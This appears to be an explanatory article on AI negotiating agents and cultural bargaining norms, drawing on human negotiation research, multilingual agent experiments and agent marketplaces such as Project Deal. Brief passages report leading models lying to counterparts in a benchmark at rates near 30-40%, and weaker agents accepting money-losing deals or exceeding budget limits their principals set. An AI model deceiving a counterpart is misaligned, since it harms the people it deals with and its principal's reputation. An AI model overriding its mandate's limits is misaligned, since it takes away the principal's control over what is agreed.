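# AI agents that negotiate for people with different cultural bargaining norms

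## Bargaining norms and the parties who hold them

An AI negotiating agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that bargains for a person or an organisation. It exchanges offers and messages with the other side and may have authority to close a deal. Such agents already trade real goods for people, as in Anthropic's Project Deal. The people two agents represent may have different ideas about how far an opening price can be from the final one, how to word a refusal, which division is fair, and when a yes becomes binding. Researchers have studied these differences among human negotiators for decades, mostly by comparing countries. Much of what they learned also applies to software agents, with some complications that human negotiators do not face.

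### A deal lost at $130

A buyer tells an agent to pay up to $100 a unit for components. The seller's agent may accept $70 or more. It opens at $130, as sellers in that trade usually do, and waits for a low counteroffer and a few rounds of haggling. But the buyer's agent treats an opening price as nearly final, and $130 is well above its limit, so it thanks the seller and leaves.

The person or organisation for whom an agent negotiates is its principal, and whoever is on the other side, human or software, is the counterpart. The mandate is what the principal has told the agent to seek, the limits on it, and what the agent may agree to without asking. One of those limits is usually a reservation price, the worst price at which a party still prefers a deal to no deal: $100 for this buyer, $70 for this seller. The prices between them, which both sides prefer to no deal, form the zone of possible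 agreement. At any price P in the zone the buyer gains 100 − P and the seller gains P − 70, so the two gains always add up to $30. That sum is the joint gain. By leaving, the buyer's agent brought about an impasse, a negotiation that ends without a deal, and the two principals together lost $30 on every unit. (An impasse can also be the right result. Had the seller needed at least $110, no price would have suited both.)

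When price is the only issue, the bargaining is distributive, meaning that each dollar one party gains is a dollar the other loses. It becomes integrative when the parties trade across several issues so that both gain. Suppose delivery two weeks later would save the seller $8 a unit and cost the buyer $3. The seller's lowest acceptable price would fall from $70 to $62 and the buyer's highest from $100 to $97, so their joint gain would rise from $30 to $35 a unit.

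Both agents in the example did their arithmetic correctly. Let m be the fraction by which the buyer's agent expects an opening price to exceed the final one. An opening of $130 then implies a final price of 130 / (1 + m), which equals the buyer's limit of $100 when m is 30%. If m is 5%, the forecast is about $124 and a deal looks hopeless. If m is 40%, the forecast is about $93, which is within the limit. The outcome therefore depended on the value of m, which neither principal had written down and each would probably have thought too obvious to mention.

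### What counts as a bargaining norm

That number is a bargaining norm, a shared expectation about how to negotiate. Four kinds of norm matter most for what follows.

Indirectness means conveying a wish or a refusal through hints, context or the pattern of offers instead of stating it. The $130 opening is an example, since the seller would have revealed the real position by how fast the later offers came down. Politeness includes protecting each other's face, the public self-image that a person wants others to respect. One seller may take "That is far too high" as useful information, and another may take it as a humiliation in front of colleagues. People's ideas of fairness determine which price inside the zone feels right to them. One principal would split the $30 equally and settle at $85, while another thinks a customer of twenty years deserves more than half. Norms of commitment determine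 when a promise is binding. If both agents write "agreed at $85", one principal may consider the matter closed while the other considers it open until somebody signs.

Different norms do not always cost the parties money. *Culture and Negotiation* summarises the negotiation researcher Jeanne Brett's distinction between culture's effect on what negotiators want and its effect on how they try to get it. When culture gives two parties different priorities, it creates room for trades like the one over delivery dates, but different strategies can keep them from finding those trades or from reaching any agreement. The buyer and seller above wanted compatible things, and the harm came entirely from how they bargained.

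### Two frameworks from the research on people

Most of the experiments on culture and negotiation describe their participants in one of two vocabularies.

The anthropologist Edward T. Hall placed ways of communicating on a scale from high-context to low-context. In high-context communication, much of the message comes from the relationship, the setting and what everyone present already knows. In low-context communication, nearly all of the message is in the words, because the speakers cannot rely on a common history. Hall put Japanese, Arab and southern European communication towards the high end and German, Scandinavian and American communication towards the low end. He also found both styles within Japan and thought the scale applied to professions and to places such as law courts.

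Hall's scheme is weak on measurement. Many researchers measure nothing and simply label participants by where Hall ranked their country. Others use questionnaires. Donghoon Kim surveyed managers in the United States, China and Korea with 16 items on topics such as confrontation, commitment and responsibility, and found differences on 15 of them, three of those only at the lenient 10% level of significance. The Americans had the lowest overall score, as Hall would have predicted. But a gap between national averages on a mixed list of attitudes does not show that people in one country put less of their meaning into words, and a 2008 meta-analysis judged the model "unsubstantiated and underdeveloped". The terms are useful for describing a message or a conversation, but there is little evidence that they describe countries, and they do not give a value for m. Willingness to haggle also varies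 with the setting, as when an American who would never haggle in a supermarket does it without embarrassment when buying a car.

The other vocabulary concerns where a person's worth comes from. In *Within- and between-culture variation*, Leung and Cohen distinguished three "cultural logics", sets of beliefs and practices organised around dignity, face or honor. The table gives the idea behind each logic and the question that Smith, Easterbrook and colleagues (2020) used to measure it in *Is an Emphasis on Dignity, Honor and Face more an Attribute*.

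| Logic | Source of a person's worth | What respondents judged about the people around them |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Inherent and equal for everyone; others cannot easily take it away | Whether they think one should be true to oneself, whatever others think |
| Face | Granted by others for fulfilling one's role; easily lost | Whether they think one should take great care not to embarrass anyone |
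| Honor | Partly one's own view of oneself, partly a reputation that one must earn and defend | Whether they feel bound to defend the family's good name |

The usual examples are North America and north-western Europe for dignity, East Asia for face, and the Middle East, North Africa and the Mediterranean for honor. This scheme improves on older ones by distinguishing face from honor. Earlier researchers had grouped both under "collectivism", but someone anxious to preserve harmony in the group may react to a rude counteroffer very differently from someone anxious to defend the family against outsiders.

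Researchers measure the three logics by survey. Yao, Ramirez-Marin and colleagues (2017), in *A Measurement Model for Dignity, Face, and Honor Cultural Norms*, built a scale of perceived norms, meaning what respondents think is usual in their culture rather than what they believe themselves. With participants from 26 cultures, the scale distinguished the three regions and accounted for differences in which negotiation strategies people regarded as normal. Aslani, Ramirez-Marin and colleagues (2016) observed behaviour in a face-to-face negotiation exercise in the United States, China and Qatar, one country for each logic. The results largely matched their predictions about how high negotiators would aim, which strategies they would use and what they would obtain. But all the participants negotiated with compatriots, so the study shows how people bargain when both sides know the same rules,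 unlike the buyer and seller in the example.

### How far a country's average can be trusted

National averages are a poor guide to individuals, which is the main objection to having an agent infer a counterpart's bargaining norms from their country. *Does Country Equate with Culture* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that had used Geert Hofstede's survey dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. Between 79% and 84% of the variation in these values was within the 32 countries and regions studied, rather than between them.

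If country accounts for a fifth of the variance, knowing it reduces the typical error of a guess by about a tenth, since the square root of 0.8 is 0.89. The improvement is probably smaller for a single person, because each data point in the meta-analysis was the average of a sample of respondents, and averaging removes the differences between them. Taras and colleagues note that Hofstede acknowledged country explained only 4.2% of the variance in his respondents' answers. At that level, the typical error falls by about 2%.

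Other groupings often distinguished people's values better than country did. Seven broad occupational categories separated people's views on unequal power and on individualism more sharply than 32 countries did. Generation and education were also more informative than country on three of the four dimensions, after allowing for their much smaller number of groups. Age itself and gender were poor guides. Taras and colleagues suggest that a Manhattan lawyer may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away.

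Surveys of dignity, face and honor have also produced unexpected results. Smith and colleagues questioned 5,064 students in 29 samples from 24 nations, and corrected for the tendency of some respondents to agree with everything. In 22 of the 29 samples, students emphasized the expected logic most. Students in Hong Kong put most emphasis on face, as expected, but those in Beijing put it on honor. So did both American samples, from Iowa and South Carolina, although the United States is the standard example of a dignity culture. Single questions put to students are a rough measure and do not establish that Iowa is an honor culture, but the results do undermine the habit of giving each country a single label. Smith and colleagues hold that every group uses all three logics and that groups differ in how often circumstances call for each.

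This objection loses some force because the 80% figure concerns values, meaning what people personally find important, whereas a bargaining norm is an expectation about what others will do and accept. People can share that expectation even if their values differ. In *Are Mediterranean Societies "Cultures of Honor?"*, Vignoles, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues (2024) asked 2,942 students in 11 societies the same questions about their own views and about what most people in their society would say. The East Asian students saw face values as the norm around them more than students elsewhere did, but did not personally hold those values more strongly. The strongest personal support for face came from the Middle East and North Africa. In a further analysis, Vignoles and colleagues found that perceived norms of honor, and not personal honor values, accounted for several earlier findings about how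 Mediterranean respondents differed from others in the way they saw themselves and related to people. Norms may therefore well be more uniform within a society than values are. None of these surveys can show how much more uniform bargaining norms are, because none measured how far an opening price may lie from the final one or when a promise binds.

The same data do not support the regional labels. Honor norms were strongest in the Middle Eastern and North African samples and weaker in Greece and Cyprus, while those in Spain and Italy were similar to those in Britain and the United States. Vignoles and colleagues call the label "honor cultures" oversimplistic for the Mediterranean. A norm also does not determine what a given person will do, because some people embrace the ideals of their culture and others reject them. In Leung and Cohen's experiments, the type of person who behaved most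 honestly and helpfully in one culture was the type least likely to do so in another.

National averages are legitimate for comparing groups and for deciding which conventions an agent should be able to handle. They can also serve as a first guess about a stranger, if the agent also considers the trade and the situation, and drops the guess as soon as the counterpart's behaviour points elsewhere. An agent should hardly ever use them to decide whether to walk away. Suppose the buyer's agent had known only that one seller in ten who opens at $130 will go down to $70. Sending a counteroffer would have taken one message and given the buyer a one-in-ten chance of an equal share of the $30. That chance was worth about $1.50 a unit.

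### Up to five sets of norms

Two human negotiators bring two sets of expectations to the table. With an agent on each side there can be five.

Each principal has a set of bargaining norms. In the example, the seller might be a family firm that has always sold to people who haggle, and the buyer a purchasing department that requests quotations and compares them. They could be in the same city. Each agent's model adds another set, learned from its training text and from later training in which its developers rewarded some answers over others. Nobody chose those conventions with this seller or buyer in mind. The language of the exchange may add a further set. A model has learned English from one body of bargaining talk and Arabic or Japanese from others, so the same mandate may lead to different offers or a different tone when the language changes.

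Fewer sets of norms are involved when both principals use the same model, or when one of them negotiates in person. This does not guarantee a better match, because two copies of one model may communicate very well and still settle on terms, or in a manner, that neither principal would recognise as normal. Having several sets of norms involved also makes it hard to find the cause when a negotiation goes wrong. The buyer's agent may have left at $130 because the purchasing department treats quotations as final, because the model tends to read prices literally, or because the exchange was in English. The transcript would look the same in all three cases, but each would need a different remedy.

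### Why an agent is not a traveller

A visitor to an unfamiliar market can also mistake an opening price of $130 for a final one. In many markets, though, walking away is part of haggling, and the seller will usually call out a lower price as the shopper turns to leave, which shows the shopper that the first price was negotiable. An agent that ends the conversation misses that lower offer, and its principal, who might have recognised the $130 as an opening price, is not there.

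The agent can also repeat the mistake far more often than a traveller could. If it contacts 1,000 suppliers and 200 of them open high by custom, it may drop all 200 in an afternoon, and the loss will fall disproportionately on sellers who follow that custom.

No one is likely to notice the error. The buyer's records will show that the supplier asked for $130 when the buyer's limit was $100, which is true and looks like a good reason to leave. The seller's records will show that the buyer lost interest after one message. Neither principal knows the other's reservation price, so neither can see that there was $30 to share, and each may come away with a slightly worse opinion of how the other does business. Someone would find the error only by comparing many negotiations and asking why so many with one group of suppliers had ended after the first offer.

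## Setting up the agent: model, language and the principal's instructions

Whoever deploys a negotiating agent chooses its model, language and instructions before the negotiation starts. Any of the three could have moved the buyer's agent away from the $130 opening. Most of the evidence on their effects comes from self-play, in which copies of the same model play both sides. A smaller part comes from markets in which agents traded people's real belongings.

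### The language of the negotiation

In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle with each other in English and in Korean over the same 12 items from American classified ads, ranging from phones to housing. Buyer and seller each had a private target price. The seller opened at the listed price, and the two took turns for up to 16 messages. Each message contained text and a structured offer, acceptance or refusal. Eom and Khandwekar also varied whether the seller needed cash quickly and whether the buyer's instructions made it cooperative, headstrong or neither. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 432 negotiations, two of which failed for technical reasons.

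The agents reached agreement in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones. The opening offers do not explain the difference. To compare items of different value, Eom and Khandwekar put prices on a common scale:

z = (price − buyer's target) / (seller's target − buyer's target)

On a scale where the buyer's target is 0 and the seller's is 1, buyers' first offers differed between the languages by only 0.024. Sellers then came down by 0.349 more in Korean than in English, while buyers conceded slightly less in Korean. For a bike that the buyer hopes to get for $100 and the seller hopes to sell for $200, the sellers' extra concession would be about $35.

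The language effect also depended on what the buyer's instructions said about its manner.

| Instruction to the buyer | Agreement in English | Agreement in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative: concede readily | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| None | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong: concede slowly, to save the deal | 34.0% | 59.7% |

Compared with no instruction, the headstrong instruction raised agreement in English by 9 points and lowered it in Korean by 14. Its wording helps explain the surprising increase in English, because it lets the buyer concede when it would otherwise lose the deal, which implies that a deal is worth saving. A buyer without this line had only a target price, which it usually treated as a limit in English. Of the 36 English negotiations between such a buyer and a seller in no hurry, 32 broke down, 28 of them because the buyer left. Giving the agent a reservation price separate from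 its target would probably have prevented many of these failures.

Agreed prices were also lower in Korean, averaging 0.263 against 0.513 in English. Eom and Khandwekar warn against reading much into this, because the language changed which negotiations ended in a deal, so the two averages cover different sets of deals. This matters much less for the cooperative buyers, since nearly all of them reached a deal in both languages. When the seller was in no hurry, they paid 0.939 in English and 0.704 in Korean, or about $194 and $170 for the bike. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain the lower prices in Korean. A company that offered this agent to sellers in both languages would unintentionally give its Korean-language users more sales at worse prices.

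Results from a second model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Flash, gave weaker support. With Qwen on both sides, agreement was 34.7% in English and 48.6% in Korean, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from zero to almost 29 points. Sellers again conceded more in Korean, by 0.121. But Qwen's language gap was about the same size for all three kinds of buyer, whereas Gemini's cooperative buyers showed none. The direction of the gap may carry over from one model to another, but these results give no reason to expect that its size will.

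Eom and Khandwekar translated the instructions along with the conversation, so some of the effect may come from how strongly an instruction reads in Korean. The translated descriptions of the buyer's manner cannot be the whole cause, because a buyer with no such description, facing a seller in no hurry, reached agreement 11.1% of the time in English and 50.0% in Korean. But that buyer still received a translated sentence containing its target price, and the Korean phrase for "target" may sound less final than the English one. Separating the effect of the instructions from that of the conversation would require varying their languages independently. Both sides also always used the same language, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether the buyer or the seller caused the change. Another model's labels suggest that sellers softened their refusals more often in Korean (11.7% of cases,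 against 3.6% in English), but this does not establish that politeness led to the agreements.

Languages other than Korean have produced smaller differences in price. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games in English, Gujarati, Hindi and Punjabi, pairing different models with each other. In the ultimatum game, one agent proposes how to divide a fixed pool, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. In the buy-sell game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, which divides 20 units of joint gain between them. In the exchange game, the agents trade from their stocks of two resources.

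| Language | Ultimatum: proposals accepted | Ultimatum: first offer | Buy-sell: seller's gain | Buy-sell: buyer's gain | Exchange: units traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 43.3 | 7.1 | 12.9 | 16.1 |
| Gujarati | 84.4% | 43.2 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 18.8 |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 45.1 | 8.2 | 11.8 | 18.7 |
| Punjabi | 86.7% | 38.0 | 8.2 | 11.8 | 18.6 |

Sinha and colleagues predicted that language would change both how agents bargain and their outcomes. The prediction about bargaining held up fairly well in the ultimatum game. Acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, first offers were lowest in Punjabi, and the game lasted longer in all three Indian languages. The prediction about outcomes failed in the buy-sell game, where the seller's gain differed by about one unit in 20 and no pair of languages differed significantly. The exchange game is harder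 to interpret. Agents traded about a sixth more in the Indian languages, which Sinha and colleagues call richer exploration, but the two players' final holdings add up to 60 units in every language, so the additional trades moved resources around without creating any joint gain that the experiment could measure.

An earlier version of the paper also included Marwadi, a language whose speakers have a reputation as traders. Sellers won more than 60% of the buy-sell games played in Marwadi, and Sinha and colleagues attributed this to a stereotype in the training text. That explanation does not fit the exchange game. The same stereotype should have helped whoever opened, but openers did worse in Marwadi than in any other language. The revised version leaves Marwadi out.

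The four models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also several generations old, and the prompts told them not to reason at length. In the Indian-language games, an English sentence told the agent to bargain only in the given language and to "negotiate accordingly", which it could have taken as a request to play a role. The English games had no such sentence. When Sinha and colleagues wrote the instruction in the target language, the ultimatum game results kept the same pattern, which is mild evidence that the language of the conversation matters more than the language of the instruction.

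Changing the language can also increase a model's computing time. Sinha and colleagues describe *The Price of Thought*, by Sherzod Hakimov and colleagues (2026), as evidence of a trade-off between performance and the computation used for reasoning in several languages. They also cite work by Tam and colleagues in which reasoning models often did their intermediate reasoning in English when the input was in another language, so an agent that haggles in Hindi may plan its concessions in English.

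These findings all describe the behavior of models. No Korean or Indian negotiator took part in either experiment, and the Korean listings kept their American locations and dollar prices. Both papers warn against drawing conclusions about the people who speak these languages.

### The choice of model

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a marketplace in which AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Claude, Anthropic's model, first interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what negotiating style. Each agent then had $100 to spend and could not consult its principal. In the market whose deals the employees later honoured, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

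Anthropic ran three more copies of this market at the same time. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12, or an eighth of the mean price of $20. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the selling agent and $65 when Opus was. People with Opus also closed about two more deals than people with Haiku.

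The people whom Haiku represented did not seem to notice. Participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on average, on a seven-point scale where the midpoint meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they saw all the outcomes side by side, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on prices. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus, so the test could have missed a moderate preference. Still, these people could compare the two models' results, which nobody can do in an ordinary market. A firm whose agent regularly loses a few percent to foreign counterparts could easily blame the way foreigners bargain when the cause is the model it bought.

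Simulated consumer sales show a similar effect. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), buyers with the weaker agent paid around 2% more than they would have in an even match, and sellers with the weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit. These losses are closer in size than they look, because the first is a percentage of the price and the second is a percentage of profit. If the $70 seller and the $100 buyer from the earlier example would have settled at $85, a price 2% higher costs the buyer $1.70, which is 11% of the $15 the buyer would have gained from the deal.

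General capability is a poor predictor of how a model will split the gain with a different model. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers took on average 40% of the joint gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Because the same model was on both sides, these averages show how it behaves in each role but reveal little about its strength. Matches between the leading models are a better test of strength, and as sellers in these, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gain and Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%, although both are highly capable. The differences between companies remained when the agents could exchange only numbers, so part of a model's bargaining norms must lie in its offers rather than its wording.

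The model can matter more than the kind of counterpart it meets. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where 18 models each ran a simulated business for a year, the share of the bargaining range that a model kept for its own side ranged from 0.60 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.7. Across six types of honest supplier, the averages differed by only 0.05. The supplier types were programmed behaviours, not cultures, so the result does not show that a counterpart's norms are unimportant. Of 12,060 finished negotiations with honest suppliers, 73 ended without a deal, and the agent had refused in 72 of them, which suggests that breakdowns come mainly from the agent.

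Models differ in how often they lie, as well as on price. *PieArena* (2026) measured lying rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but single-digit or low double-digit rates for xAI's models. Two models that earn equal profits could therefore affect a principal's reputation very differently.

Some models also fail to keep to a limit. Liang and Xu instructed every agent to reject contracts that would lose it money. One side still accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations involving the weakest model from each company, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the best. Nearly all the failures came from the two models without built-in reasoning. In an example from the Stanford work, a buyer had a budget of $500 for an iPhone that usually costs $1,000, and the agent agreed to $900, which was a discount but $400 over budget. A principal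 can prevent this by having ordinary software compare every price with the limit before the agent sends an acceptance.

Newer comparisons are on the way. In December 2026, Yale announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, but the announcement didn't name the models or the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). Most of the models in the studies above already have successors, so a principal should treat the rankings as out of date, though it is well established that models differ greatly. The principal should also test the specific pairing of models it expects to face.

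### Instructions about manner and instructions about money

The participants in Project Deal had different ideas about how to bargain, although they worked in the same office. One wanted an agent that would seem nice and not like a haggler, because the counterparts were coworkers. Another asked for hard bargaining and lowball first offers. Anthropic found that instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on the price a seller got or a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference was because they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. The agents could also follow instructions about manner. One spoke as a down-on-his-luck cowboy throughout, as its principal had requested.

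Liang and Xu changed a different kind of instruction and got a large effect. They gave each agent a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a gain is worth if it comes one round later. A profit of π agreed in round t counts as:

δ^(t − 1) × π

An agent with δ = 0.9 values $10 in the next round at $9 now, and an agent with δ = 0.4 values it at $4. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers shows why this should matter. If both sides know everything about each other, the side that makes the first offer gets this share of the joint gain:

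(1 − δ_other) / (1 − δ_own × δ_other)

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $70 and a buyer will pay no more than $100, which leaves $30 to divide. If the buyer makes the first offer and has a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, while the seller's is 0.4, the buyer should get 94% of the $30 and pay about $72. If the two discount factors are swapped, the buyer should get 16% and pay about $95.

In Liang and Xu's game, the buyer also had private information about demand, so the benchmark was more complicated. It gave the buyer about 91% of the gain when the buyer was the patient side and 13% when the seller was. With the agents, the buyer's share averaged 71% and 40%. Patience shifted the split in the expected direction, but the agents stayed much closer to an even split than in the benchmark.

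Liang and Xu report that four factors (patience, the model's capability tier, the buyer's type and who proposed first) together explained 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, or about 14% of the total. The calculation did not include the company behind the model, although in self-play the difference between OpenAI's average of 40% and Qwen's 70% was as large as the difference that patience made.

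One study found that instructions had no clear effect, and the other found a big one. The most likely reason is what the instructions required the agent to do. A discount factor changes the value of waiting. An agent with δ = 0.4 that turns down an offer gives up 60% of its payoff in the next round. Telling the agent to "negotiate hard" doesn't change the payoff, and the model can sound tough while conceding at its usual pace. Eom and Khandwekar's cooperative buyers fit this explanation. Their instructions contained no formula but specified how readily to concede, and the agreement rate in English rose from 25.0% to 98.6%, at prices close to the seller's target.

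Other differences may have contributed. Liang and Xu's agents knew each other's discount factors, so an impatient seller knew that the buyer would lose little by waiting, whereas nobody in Project Deal announced which agents had orders to be tough. Liang and Xu's agents also had a single counterpart and earned nothing without a deal, while agents in Project Deal could trade with dozens of others, which limits what anyone can gain by holding out.

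The Project Deal result is also less certain than it sounds. Anthropic assigned models at random but let people choose their own instructions, then had Claude judge from the interviews who had been aggressive. After adjusting for asking prices, the estimated effect for aggressive sellers was about a dollar. That is more than a third of the advantage of having Opus as the seller, but it would be hard to detect with 69 people and a median price of $12. Asking prices are also instructions, so part of the $6 may have come from the higher prices that aggressive sellers gave their agents, though these sellers may simply have owned better things.

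Other experiments have found that it matters who writes the instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote prompts for agents that then met in more than 180,000 negotiations. The entrants came from over 40 countries, according to MIT Sloan. Liang and Xu cite the competition as evidence that the strategy in a prompt is a central influence on the outcome. Liang and Xu also describe an experiment by Imas and colleagues (2025) in which different people wrote prompts for the same model, and the results reproduced and amplified the differences between those people. Anthropic acknowledges that its own finding is in some tension with this. An experiment that randomly assigned both tone and concession rules within one market could settle much of the disagreement.

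A principal who wants a firm agent should express that firmness as numbers and rules, which need not always match the principal's actual situation. When delay cost the principal little, five of Liang and Xu's nine models earned more as buyers if the prompt made them less patient than the principal was. As sellers, all nine did best on average when the prompt gave the principal's true patience. When delay cost more, seven of the nine did better as sellers with a prompt that exaggerated their patience. No single setting worked for every model and role, so the principal has to test which one suits their agent.

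### What to ask the principal

A short interview misses much of what an agent needs to know about its principal. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel in which employees at six offices exchanged books. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic traced most of the market's shortfall to what agents did not know about their principals, and less of it to how they traded. It also reran the markets dozens of times and again found that the model made more difference than the instructions, which could not supply facts the interview had missed.

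If an agent may meet other bargaining norms, the interview has to draw out things the principal considers too obvious to mention. The principal should give limits first and a target separately, since a model given only one figure may treat it as the walk-away point. Priorities are easier to obtain as exchange rates than as a ranking. An agent can work out which trades to accept from "two weeks' delay costs us $3 a unit", whereas "delivery matters less than price" gives it little guidance.

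The agent also needs a figure for the value of the relationship. The interviewer can ask how much more the principal would pay this supplier than a stranger for the same goods, and whether the principal's limit already includes that amount, so that the agent does not count it twice. Questions about tone work best with sample messages. Most people can say at once whether they would be embarrassed to send "That is far too high", even if they could not describe their style.

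Few people can state their standard of fairness in the abstract either, but a buyer can say whether $92 would still seem acceptable if they learned that the seller could have gone down to $70. Some buyers will be happy with any price under their limit, while others will feel cheated and may need an agent that presses harder or asks the seller about costs.

The last instruction covers what the agent should do when following the principal's own custom would cost money. If the purchasing department's agent takes the $130 quotation as final when the seller would have settled at $85, the department loses $15 a unit, or $7,500 on an order of 500. Many principals will then say that the custom was only a habit and that the agent may haggle, but others will want to keep theirs. For example, a family firm may always give an old customer a small reduction at the end, and may be glad to pay $1 a unit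 to do so. Either answer is legitimate, but the agent needs it before negotiating, along with the most that the principal would pay to keep the custom.

Here is a completed mandate for the buyer. The $100 limit, the cost of late delivery and the practice of treating quotations as final come from the earlier example. The other answers are invented.

| Question | Entry in the mandate |
|---|---|
| What is the limit? | Pay no more than $100 a unit, or $97 if delivery comes two weeks late. Do not disclose either figure. |
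| What would be a good price? | Aim for $80. Missing this target is no reason to leave. |
| What may the agent trade? | Delivery may be up to two weeks late if the price falls by more than $3. Do not trade away quality. |
| What is the relationship worth? | The limits already include $2 for a supplier we can use again. Subtract $2 for a single purchase. |
| Which tone is acceptable? | Be courteous and brief. Give a reason for each refusal. Make no threats and no false statements. |
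| What is a fair division? | We do not need more than half of the gain. If the seller documents its costs, propose an even split. |
| What if our custom would cost money? | We treat quotations as final, but only from habit. Make a counteroffer to any first price, and continue for up to six rounds while the seller is still moving. |
| What may the agent agree to alone? | Up to 500 units within these limits. Refer any other term to the purchasing manager. |

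The last entry covers the principal's permission, not whether the agent's agreement is legally binding. The software around the agent, not the model, should enforce the price limits and the quantity.

With this mandate, the agent would answer the $130 opening with a counteroffer. If the two sides then haggled to $85 with normal delivery, each would gain $15 a unit. The third entry gives the buyer's agent a reason to ask whether a later date would help. A delay would save the seller $8 a unit, lowering its minimum price to $62, and would lower the buyer's limit to $97. At a price of $79, the seller would then gain $17 and the buyer $18.

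## Reading indirect messages and repairing misunderstandings

The buyer's agent answers the $130 opening with this mandate, but it does not yet know what the seller wants. A later delivery date would add $5 a unit to the joint gain, because the delay saves the seller $8 and costs the buyer $3. Each side knows only its own figure, so unless one finds out the other's, they will probably settle near $85 with normal delivery, without learning that a better deal was possible.

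### Asking, or watching the offers

An agent can learn a counterpart's priorities in one exchange by asking whether the price or the date matters more, if the answer is truthful. But if a seller admits that a delay saves $8, the buyer may demand most of that saving. The counterpart may also lie, as one leading model did roughly 40% of the time in *PieArena*. Some people also find the question too blunt.

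An agent can also infer priorities from the pattern of offers, though this is slower. A seller who keeps lowering the price but always returns to a late delivery date is showing how much that date matters. Offers are harder to fake than statements, because the other side can accept them. A seller who pretended not to care about the date by offering normal delivery for little extra money might have to deliver on those terms.

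*Talking it through* (Adair and Loewenstein, 2013), a review of research on how negotiators respond to each other's moves, reports that East Asian negotiators state their priorities less often than North Americans do and exchange the same information through series of offers. The review links this to norms of indirectness and harmony, but it also describes offers as a way to search for information when trust is low. A seller who avoids the buyer's question may therefore be following a custom, or may not trust the buyer with the answer. The buyer can learn from the seller's offers in either case, but apologising for being blunt helps only if the seller is following a custom.

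How researchers classify an offer also affects what they find. Most treat an offer that covers several issues as an attempt to create joint gain, since it points to a possible trade. Adair and Loewenstein note that researchers disagree about offers on a single issue. Some classify "$110" as a claim on the other side's money, while others see a series of such offers as trial and error that can lead to a good trade. It is often impossible to tell from one offer alone which interpretation is right.

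### What happened when Japanese and American managers bargained

Brett and Okumura (1998), in *Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation*, compared 47 simulated negotiations between Americans, 18 between Japanese and 30 between an American and a Japanese. Mixed pairs achieved lower joint gains than either same-culture group. They understood each other's priorities less well and more often missed the value of an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing.

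Adair, Okumura and Brett (2001), in *Negotiation behavior when cultures collide*, then analysed transcripts to see how the managers had negotiated. The Americans exchanged information directly, whoever they were negotiating with. The Japanese used indirect means such as offers with each other but switched to the direct style with Americans, according to the summary in Imai (2007), in *The Culturally Intelligent Negotiator*. The Americans still had trouble following, and kept asking questions to clarify or confirm what they had heard.

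The Japanese managers in the mixed pairs judged the Americans' priorities accurately, while the Americans were poor at judging theirs. The Japanese could have used this knowledge to propose good trades, but Imai suggests that they may have been less motivated to look for joint gains with foreigners than with each other. Brett and Okumura's results also indicate that mixed pairs were less able to turn information about priorities into joint gain, even when it was available. An agent could do better at this. Once it has estimates of what each issue is worth to both sides, ordinary software can list the possible packages and pick out those that are better than the current offer for everyone.

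These results are old and come from few Japanese pairs. *Looking inside Japanese-Japanese Intracultural Business Negotiation* points out that even a 2007 paper by Adair and colleagues reused data from the late 1990s, and that much of the common wisdom about Japanese negotiators comes from the bubble economy of 1986 to 1991 and the years just after it. But Imai lists earlier experiments that also found a loss in mixed pairs. English-speaking Canadians earned less jointly with French-speaking Canadians than among themselves, and Mexican and Norwegian negotiators together earned less than Norwegians did.

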